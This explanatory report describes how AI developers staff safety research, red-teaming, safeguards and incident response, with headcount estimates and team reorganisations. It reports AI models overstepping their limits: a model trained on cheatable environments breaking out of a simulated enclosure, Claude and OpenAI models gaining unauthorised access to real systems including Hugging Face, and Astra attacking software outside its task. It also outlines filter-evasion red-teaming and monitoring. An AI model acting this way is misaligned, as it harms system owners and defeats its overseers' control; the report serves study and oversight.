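# How safety research, red-teaming and incident response are staffed across AI developers

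## What counts as safety work at an AI developer, and who can do it?

AI safety work means finding out how advanced AI models can cause harm, making that harm less likely, and dealing with it when it occurs. Much of it happens inside developers, the companies that train general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Developers' employees share the work with contractors, outside testing organisations, government institutes, members of the public and, increasingly, AI systems.

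Safety work has no agreed definition, so any count of safety staff depends on the definition used. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's goals, separates security (preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models), safeguards (preventing dangerous use of them) and alignment (ensuring that the models do not cause harm of their own accord). Anthropic adds that many of these goals need people from different departments to coordinate. An engineer who repairs a faulty scoring script may therefore be doing safety work without having "safety" in their job title.

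### Six kinds of work

Safety research investigates why models behave harmfully and how to prevent it. Its main branches include alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend) and interpretability (reading a model's internal workings). Researchers design experiments, train or prompt models, and read the results. One experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) used 80 training environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks that developers use to train models by rewarding successful attempts. All 80 had flaws that let a model score well by cheating. Researchers deliberately trained a model on them and then put it through simulated security tests, where it tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other simulated systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave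 to the same degree. Such work produces findings, and this one is most useful to the people who build and vet training environments.

Dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted unprompted. The evaluator sets a task, supplies the tools, watches the run and checks whether a success is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's security experts had the Astra model look for unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The experts could supervise for safety and validate the outcome, but they could not give the model any ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then determined that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. Developers use the capability ratings from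 such evaluations to decide what protections a model needs. This test also produced reports of flaws for the software's maintainers to fix.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a model to find harmful behaviour or weak protections. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, breaks an exercise into four steps: assemble a team and set objectives, write and enter attack prompts, analyse the outputs, and act on the findings. Red-teamers change the attack according to what the last attempt produced, whereas a benchmark test puts the same fixed prompts to every model. In Ofcom's example, they might discover that deliberate misspellings get past a content filter. The team gives a record of the attacks that worked to the people who maintain the filters, who use it to close the gaps. This flexibility makes it hard to compare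 results between exercises that use different attacks.

The name "red-teaming" comes from Cold War military simulations in the United States. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* explains that red stood for the enemy team and blue for the home team. IEEE Spectrum dates the practice to US government and military circles in the 1960s. Computer-security specialists adopted the term for authorised break-ins, and AI developers took it from them.

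Safeguards are the filters, monitors and usage rules that block or detect harmful use or behaviour. Staff write the rules, build and test the filters, and examine suspicious accounts. OpenAI gave Astra a two-tier misuse filter. A fast classifier checks whether a message touches on biological, chemical or cyber risks, and a slower model evaluates the flagged messages and can block the reply. Accounts that cross a risk threshold get deeper automated review and sometimes human review, after which OpenAI may restrict or ban the user. This work produces a running system and ongoing enforcement decisions, and product teams depend on both when they offer the model to customers.

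Security staff protect the developer's computers and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They remove unneeded access rights, restrict network traffic and test the sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, in which models run. Anthropic, for example, set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Everyone who trains or tests a model works on this infrastructure. Security staff were once mainly concerned with intruders, but Anthropic now also counts its own models hacking their way out as a risk.

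Incident response covers detecting, containing, investigating and reporting a harmful event, and fixing its causes. A responder receives an alert, reads the record of what the model did, and decides whether to stop it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI designed its newer monitoring tools to alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to trigger an automatic pause if the alert is not resolved in that window. An incident report and a list of fixes follow, and some of the fixes change other people's work. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and has added tests for the behaviour, including a security exercise with no legitimate solution.

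### One model from training to use

Security and alignment work can start while a model is still being trained, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain training, including some of Astra's, while staff isolated the training systems more securely, expanded monitoring and strengthened alignment training. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. AI systems also took part in the work at this stage. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models had a significant role in supervising.

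Capability evaluation began to affect Astra's schedule in August. OpenAI judged that the model might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability linked to stronger protections in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until those protections were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

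Employees use a model before the public does, and this internal use carries its own risks. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use of Astra, then restricted its deployment for a period before making it more widely available inside the company. Monitors covered all of the model's use of software tools and paged people who could stop it. Safeguards and incident response were therefore running while only OpenAI's staff were using the model.

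More groups tested Astra before its release. Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking ability on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for misaligned behaviour. SecureBio tested whether the biological safeguards refused harmful requests and let harmless ones through. Four private red-teaming organisations searched for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch.

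Safety work continued in a different form after OpenAI released Astra, first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI had meanwhile set up a round-the-clock programme to investigate newly discovered jailbreaks, and its monitors continued to check the model's reasoning and actions as customers used it. Evaluators also still had work to do, and OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to explain the limits of its alignment tests and again on 22 September to correct health scores from a misconfigured evaluation.

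### The people and systems that do it

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowdworkers and end-users among those who red-team models. With a few additions, the list also covers the people who do safety work as a whole.

Employees usually have the most access. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and the confidential policies behind its safeguards. Red-teamers don't all need technical training. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for including management, legal and risk staff, who can question a system's design and the rules around it.

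Contracted experts bring specialist knowledge, such as virology, to a defined task. Vendors' staff work for firms that sell testing or review. Crowdworkers do predefined tasks on an online platform and are paid for each one. Ofcom notes that Anthropic has had crowdworkers compare two models' answers to judge which is more helpful or less harmful, and Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of crowdworkers to provoke harmful content. Volunteers are unpaid and include people who join a public red-teaming event and people who report a jailbreak they found by chance.

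An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or examines the developer's safety work. Anthropic names outside evaluators on its Transparency Hub, including METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Evaluator staff who work inside the developer, with access to some internal systems, are embedded assessors. Government institutes do similar testing; the best known are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their technical teams have also tested protections, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with materially improving the company's security.

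AI systems now do the work of several of these roles. OpenAI's GPT-Red generates attacks on other models, and classifiers screen far more transcripts than any staff could read. People still choose the targets and decide many of the unclear cases.

The categories overlap. The same private company can look like a vendor when it probes a model for a fee and like an outside evaluator when it publishes its own conclusions. The two roles differ in the terms of the work, though the task may be identical.

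### Performing, paying and deciding

Descriptions of safety work often fail to distinguish who performs it, who pays for it, and who can act on the result. These can be three different parties.

| Work | Who performs it | Who pays | Who can act on the result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty on Anthropic's safeguards | Independent researchers | Anthropic, through the HackerOne platform | Anthropic | Anthropic |
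| Alignment tests of Astra by UK AISI | Government staff | The UK government | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Jailbreak tests of Astra | Four private organisations | No terms given | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Review of Anthropic's training environments | Automated monitors and employees | Anthropic | Reviewers, who can dismiss a warning, and the environments' owners, who make repairs | Anthropic |
| Monitoring of Astra in customers' hands | AI classifiers | OpenAI | The monitoring system, which can pause a task, and some users, who can resume it | OpenAI |

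Being independent of a developer does not give an evaluator power over it. In UK AISI's simulated security exercises, Astra attacked open-source software outside the scope of the task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute cautioned that Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, which makes the result harder to interpret. It was up to OpenAI to decide how to respond, and the company published the finding in the same document that announced the release.

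Inside companies, too, finding a problem is separate from deciding what to do about it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about its training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use too long. The company shares its Risk Reports, which set out whether it will continue to develop and deploy its models, with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members. Ofcom advises any firm that red-teams a model to keep open the option of cancelling its release if the weaknesses are excessive.

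### Assigned, volunteered or required

Safety work can be voluntary for the person who does it or for the company. A user who reports a jailbreak in their spare time is a volunteer, whereas Anthropic assigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from April 2026. Work that a manager assigns may still fulfil a commitment that the company made voluntarily. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, but it wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, and with other regulations. The same employee could run tests under both documents.

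Safety work described as "required" may be required by a developer's own policy rather than by law. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, the requirement came from its own Preparedness Framework, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily. Even a legal duty may not specify the method. The UK's Online Safety Act requires the social media and search services it covers to assess the risks of their generative AI features, but in 2024 Ofcom was still considering whether to recommend red-teaming for this.

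## How many people do safety work, and where?

Developers rarely publish how many people they employ on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked companies for the size of each technical safety team in full-time equivalents (FTEs, where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee). Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving sizes, and the index shows no answer from Google DeepMind to this question.

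Most figures therefore come from outsiders, who have to decide for themselves which jobs count as safety work. Their choices greatly affect the estimates, which for OpenAI alone range from 15 people to about 200.

### A count from public profiles

Parmy Olson complained of a "disturbing imbalance" between spending on safety roles and spending on more powerful systems in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026. The column, which Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, puts 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is at most about 3.4% of the four companies' estimated combined workforce of more than 11,000.

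After the companies declined to give Olson their own numbers, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. The definition was wide, covering alignment, security and efforts to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. Glass.ai also looked beyond job titles to people who call themselves "member of technical staff", and it included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

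These choices could make the estimate too high or too low. The 373 may include bug-bounty participants who are not full-time employees, or not employees at all. But engineers with sparse profiles and generic titles are easy to miss. Olson thought the search had probably missed relevant staff at each company and called the result a rough approximation.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but again gave no alternatives. The column has a separate figure only for Anthropic, where Glass.ai estimated 119 people. Anthropic replied that this materially understated the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was embedded across all its key teams. Four months later, the company said it employed "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). That must mean at least 200, though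 Anthropic did not explain who was included. Some of the gap may come from recent hiring, and some may come from people whose public profiles do not mention safety.

### A count of research teams

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the size of the whole field, including universities and non-profit organisations. The author listed organisations, partly with the AI search tool Gemini Deep Research, and estimated each one's FTEs from its website. The LessWrong version estimates that there were 604 technical FTEs worldwide in 2025. Another version puts the figure at 620, at 68 active organisations, and adds 489 people in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The author's estimate for 2022 was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

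AI developers account for about one in seven of the 620 FTEs on the technical list: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. xAI is not on the list.

The figures for developers are so low because of how the author counted staff. For companies that do not publish their team sizes, the author estimated the number of full-time researchers from research agendas and published results. The author counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. The work of someone who maintains a misuse filter or investigates suspicious accounts would barely appear in a research agenda.

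In the comments, one reader was surprised to see so few technical safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The author conceded that the estimates could be too low, since both companies had been growing rapidly, and that large numbers of staff who sometimes worked on safety could add significantly to the total. Another reader argued that the analysis counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses researchers who split their time between ordinary benchmarks and alignment, as well as academics who work on safety full time without using the label.

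The lists also overcount in places. The non-technical list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, but a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of them did work relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. The list that totals 620 includes Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one entry and 40 in the other. The totals are best read as rough estimates.

The undercount of developers has a large effect on their estimated share of technical safety staff. If Glass.ai's 373 replaced the 85 FTEs listed for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that share would rise from about 15% to about 42%. This substitution favours the companies, because it applies a wide definition to them and a narrow one to universities and non-profits. Still, the available data cannot show whether most safety specialists work at developers or elsewhere.

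### Why OpenAI has 15 safety staff, or 200

The higher figure for OpenAI comes from the 2026 court case between Elon Musk and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a live news update on the case, reports that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, described the company's safety groups, which include a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team, an alignment team, a model policy team and other teams focused on investigations.

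Most of the gap between 15 and 200 comes from which kinds of work are counted. The field growth analysis lists 15 FTEs in technical research at OpenAI and, separately, 10 in non-technical governance work, for a total of 25. Kolter's description also includes people who build safeguards, run evaluations before a release, write the model spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave) and investigate misuse. These people can work full-time on safety without their work counting as safety research in the analysis. No source breaks the 200 down by team.

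Reorganisation has also made safety researchers harder to find. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that nearly half the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI also dissolved two teams that worked on such risks, superalignment and AGI readiness. Kolter said that other teams now do some of the dissolved teams' research. Anyone who searches by the names of known safety teams will miss that work.

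A third figure falls between the other two. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* refers to "dozens" of people at OpenAI and other rivals on teams like xAI's safety team. These teams work to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Their work is broader than alignment research but leaves out much of what Kolter described.

The total could be higher than 200. Kolter's list, as reported, has no team for protecting the company's computers and model weights, although Glass.ai counted security as safety work. Part-time work also complicates the count. Ten engineers who each spend one day a week on safety do the work of two full-time employees, but a headcount would include either all ten or none. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers, more than all the safety staff Glass.ai had found there a month earlier.

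The figure of 200 is also hard to reconcile with Glass.ai's total of 373. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 leaves 254 people for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. If 200 of them were at OpenAI, only 54 would remain for the other two, which seems low given that Google DeepMind says it has an extensive team working on safety. Glass.ai probably found well under 200 people at OpenAI.

Calculating the share of staff who do safety work also requires total headcounts. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo (2026) for a technology news site, puts the company's workforce at roughly 4,500 in July 2026. The Information reports around 3,000 employees at Anthropic in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. Olson's column gives a figure of about 4,000 for Google DeepMind. The table combines these totals with the safety counts.

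| Developer | Who counts as safety staff | Safety staff | All staff | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | Anyone whose public profile suggests safety work | 373 (March 2026) | More than 11,000 | About 3.4% | Mint |
| Anthropic | The same | 119 (March 2026) | About 3,000 | 4.0% | Mint; The Information |
| Anthropic | People "dedicated to safety", in the company's words | At least 200 (July 2026) | About 3,000 | At least 6.7% | Axios; The Information |
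| OpenAI | Safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations | About 200 (2026) | About 4,500 | 4.4% | *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*; Palazzolo |
| OpenAI | Technical safety researchers | 15 (2025) | About 4,500 | 0.3% | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*; Palazzolo |
| Google DeepMind | Technical safety researchers | 30 (2025) | About 4,000 | 0.8% | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*; Mint |

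The last two rows divide a 2025 estimate by a 2026 workforce, which makes the shares look somewhat smaller than they were in 2025. The shares depend far more on who counts as safety staff than on the dates. OpenAI's share is about thirteen times higher with Kolter's teams than with researchers alone. The shares don't measure what the staff achieve. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won a Nobel Prize.

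### What job postings add

Public job advertisements offer a second way to see where companies want to grow. The research organisation Epoch AI links to a daily archive of postings from OpenAI and Anthropic on its *Leading AI companies* page. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analyses the roles open in early March 2026, the same month as Olson's column.

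Jobs in sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research made up far less, at 12% and 7%. OpenAI's 21 roles in chip development were 3% of its total, which implies that it had around 700 open roles, about 50 of them in research. It advertised more than twice as many jobs helping customers adopt its products as jobs in research.

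Denain and Hutcheson do not report safety jobs as a separate category. Some of the research roles may be in alignment or interpretability, and other safety jobs may be among the engineering, policy and legal roles. Anthropic, for example, was hiring people to build training environments and manage the vendors who supply them. Careful work in those roles could prevent harmful behaviour without being counted as safety work.

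Four months later Axios reported that Anthropic had 32 openings for one kind of safety work, preventing misuse of its models. They included jobs for specialists in chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. One advertisement was for an "Enforcement Analyst focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms". Pay was in the middle to upper $200,000s. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher in biological and chemical risks.

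These were vacancies, and Axios did not report how many Anthropic filled. If each added one employee, the 32 would increase Glass.ai's count for Anthropic by more than a quarter. They would add little or nothing to the field growth analysis, because enforcing rules against misuse is not technical safety research.

Postings have other limits as a measure of staffing. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet. One advertisement may lead to ten hires, one hire or none. Postings also leave out people who move to safety from another job in the same company, and they do not distinguish replacements from new positions. The March figures are good evidence that both companies were expanding sales much faster than research, but much weaker evidence about the size of either company's safety staff.

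### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Outside the three largest Western safety employers, figures are sparse. xAI did not answer Olson's emails or the Future of Life Institute's survey. Two people familiar with the company told The Washington Post that its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Neither account includes a figure from the company.

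Meta told the institute about two groups, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and one for AI security, but didn't say how large they are. The only number comes from the field growth analysis, which estimates that Meta's superintelligence division had 5 FTEs working on alignment and safety in 2025. That estimate has the same weakness as the estimate of 15 for OpenAI, and it probably leaves out most of the people who build Meta's safeguards.

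Z.ai's "10+" is the only company figure for a Chinese developer in the survey. The survey asked about technical safety research, but the figure refers to Z.ai's Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers. The Center is therefore more comparable to OpenAI's safety systems team than to the 15 researchers, and comparing 10 with 15 would make the two companies look far more alike than they are.

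For Alibaba Cloud, the institute describes safety work by the Qwen model team and Alibaba's security team but gives no headcount for either. Neither the institute's index nor the field growth analysis includes a staff figure for DeepSeek or the French developer Mistral. None of the three companies answered the survey.

National totals are even harder to estimate. The field growth analysis includes a few Chinese groups, such as Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University with 10 FTEs, the China AI Safety and Development Association with 10 and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance with 5. A commenter urged the author to look for missing Chinese research institutes. The analysis does not sort its list by country, and a sum of the Chinese entries would depend as much on how well an English-language search had covered China as on how many people do safety work there.

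### Evaluators, universities and governments

Organisations outside the developers are small, and they are easier to count because many do little except safety work. The field growth analysis gives METR 31 FTEs and Apollo Research 19 in 2025. Both study models from several developers, and their combined 50 FTEs are fewer than half the number of people Glass.ai found at Anthropic. Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy models, had 10 FTEs, and the interpretability company Goodfire had 29.

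University groups on the technical list add up to about 130 FTEs. Most have ten people or fewer. The largest are the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20, and David Krueger's group at Cambridge, with 15. The true academic total is probably higher because, as the commenter pointed out, some researchers do safety work without calling it that.

| Government body | Estimated FTEs, 2025 | Kind of work on the lists |
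|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 75 | 50 technical, 25 governance |
| European AI Office | 50 | Governance |
| CAISI (United States) | 10 | Governance |

These government figures come from the same analysis and are equally uncertain. The labels are also crude, because CAISI tests models and safeguards as well as working on governance. Even so, the difference between the British and American bodies is striking, given that the largest American developers each employ thousands of people. Axios concluded in July 2026 that talent was flocking to the private sector instead of government, but gave no staff numbers.

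The 2025 estimates may already be out of date. A June 2026 copy of *Coverage roster*, a list of vacancies at safety organisations, had 24 open roles at Goodfire, 15 at the Center for AI Safety, 12 at Apollo Research, 6 at UK AISI and 3 at METR. Goodfire was advertising almost as many jobs as it had staff on the earlier list. This is weak evidence of growth, for the same reasons as the developers' postings and because the list is one person's work, but it suggests that some outside organisations were trying to expand quickly.

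### Money and computing power

Staff numbers don't measure the computing power researchers have for training and testing models, which is another large input to safety work. A small team with plenty of computing power can run experiments that a larger team without much of it cannot. When OpenAI set up its superalignment team in 2023, it promised 20% of its computing power to safety research. It dissolved the team within a year.

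Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The estimate does not separate safety from other uses. One percentage point of that quarterly spending is almost $100 million, so even a small change in safety's share could matter more than dozens of new hires.

The clearest funding figure comes from the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit side. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the foundation had initially committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience. On 24 March 2026, the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within 12 months, with AI resilience as a core focus. This includes support for independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic safety research. OpenAI did not specify in its answer how the $1 billion would be split between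 health and resilience. The foundation's spending is separate from the budget for OpenAI's own safety teams.

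## Do safety staff work in a separate team or inside other teams?

Developers can put safety staff in a separate team, which has its own leader and safety as its main task, or distribute them among research, product and other teams, where they report to those teams' managers. Large developers tend to combine the two approaches, and both OpenAI and Google changed how they do so in the summer of 2026.

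### Who decides what safety staff do

Suppose a researcher wants to spend a week testing whether a new model hides its mistakes, and the test needs many chips shortly before launch. In a separate safety team, the head of safety decides whether the test is worth running and can supply the chips if the team has its own allocation. A researcher inside the team training the model has to ask a manager who needs the same chips to finish training. That manager may well agree, and may understand the test better than a head of safety would, but also has a deadline to meet.

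| Question | Separate safety team | Distributed safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities? | The head of safety | The manager of the research or product team |
| Who controls computing power? | The head of safety, if the team has its own allocation | The manager of the research or product team |
| Who hears about a problem first? | The head of safety | The manager responsible for the model or product |
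| Who can delay a release? | Usually company leaders, on the safety team's advice | Usually company leaders, on the advice of the team that built the model |

Often neither kind of team has the power to delay a release. OpenAI's leadership, for example, had the final say on GPT-6 Astra. Safety staff can still influence the timing when a policy requires action after a particular test result, as when OpenAI slowed work on Astra because the model might reach the Critical level. But the person who judges whether a model has reached that level may report to a manager who is also responsible for releasing it.

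Mixed arrangements are common because the tasks differ. A company can put safety engineers in its product teams and keep a small separate group to review launches, or it can keep its specialists together and lend them out. OpenAI already had a mixture before its July 2026 reorganisation. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, the alignment team, one of the safety groups Zico Kolter listed, worked at the centre of research because it helped to train the models. The groups' names alone did not show how close each was to the people building the models.

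### Superalignment and its 20%

By December 2023, OpenAI had divided some of its safety work between two teams, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The Safety Systems team was responsible for preventing misuse of existing models and products, while the Superalignment team worked on safety for future superintelligent models, meaning AI far more capable than people.

OpenAI's Superalignment team was clearly separate, with its own subject and leaders, and the company had promised 20% of its computing power to the work. The promise addressed the problem that long-term research competes for chips with products customers already pay for. Fortune later reported that the team never got the promised computing power. Even when a company has promised a share, someone has to approve each request, and the team evidently could not make OpenAI keep to the figure.

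Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, and the Superalignment team ended the same month. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint that safety had become less of a priority at the company over the preceding years. Because his complaint was about the company's priorities, moving safety staff to a different part of the organisation might not have resolved it.

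Other departures followed. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) had left. He told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 of about 30 remained. He did not think they had coordinated their departures and described people "individually giving up". These figures are one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left. They also don't show the order of events. Some people may have left because the company broke up their team, but its leader's resignation was itself a reason to break the team up.

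In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years, and the company absorbed his team into others. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He distinguished it from the question of whether the company was on track to be ready in time.

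According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Sam Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team at OpenAI, which was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI later disbanded the team and moved its seven employees to other teams, and Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". Gizmodo dates the disbanding to February 2026 and suggests that Mission Alignment was the successor to Superalignment. It was a poor substitute, because its job was to promote the mission, while Superalignment was a research group with a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power. Ending Mission Alignment therefore probably removed much less research than ending Superalignment had.

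### The merger of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, according to a Wired report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who moved from vice-president of research and head of alignment to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who had held the job since 2024 and was leaving.

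To explain the change, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, he said that safety work should be integrated with the development of the most advanced models and have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

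*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter commentary, objects to the reporting line. Glaese reports to Chen, the executive responsible for research, so Chen also oversees the safety teams. If a safety finding threatened the research schedule, Chen would be responsible for both.

A more favourable view of the merger is that OpenAI gave a safety specialist a larger role in research, since Glaese came from alignment. How much influence she gained depends on whether she can change a training run or a launch date when other research leaders object. In reported remarks, Chen promised her teams a role in such decisions but did not say who would prevail in a disagreement.

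According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. If so, the first attempt had not solved the coordination problem that Chen described.

Several other people responsible for safety or ethics left at around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam, the ethics head Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. It also cites a Wired report that the reorganisation of OpenAI's alignment teams was "messy". Unlike Leike's, these departures were not necessarily protests, since senior people from sales and operations were leaving too. One of Axios' sources described the wider wave as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Whatever the reasons, the safety teams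 had to deal with a change of managers while the company was speeding up.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain the danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Constantin's (2026) account of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk.

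OpenAI disputed this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) records that OpenAI gave the same statement to a second outlet. The Next Web added the denial to its article on 18 August and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publication. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

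In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, and neither claims that OpenAI stopped assessing those risks. The accounts disagree about whether the people who do this work still form a team.

*OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead Preparedness, would now concentrate on AI systems that can improve themselves. That matches one of the three subjects in OpenAI's statement, which names no overall head of Preparedness below Jain. So Scandinaro most likely went from leading the whole team to leading one subject, and Jain became the first person up the hierarchy responsible for all three. OpenAI may still call the people involved the "Preparedness team", but a separate team needs its own leader, and on this reading Preparedness no longer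 had one whose job was only preparedness.

Constantin's original article concluded that no single team now had a complete overview. OpenAI could answer that Jain had one. But she also ran the rest of the safety organisation, and if the reporting lines announced in July still applied, a concern about biological risk had to go through her and Glaese before it reached Chen.

The reports also conflict on whether anyone lost their job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts" before the company's planned IPO, while Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost their job. A list of the team's members before and after July would settle most of this, but OpenAI has not published one.

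The disbanding of the Preparedness team cannot explain the attack on Hugging Face, which happened despite the team still being in place. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the attack to July, and the Financial Times reported that the team existed until the end of that month. The framework that the team applied stayed in force. OpenAI rated Astra Critical a month after the team's reported end, so somebody was still making these assessments, though the rating does not show how good they were.

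### Google moves a team towards policy

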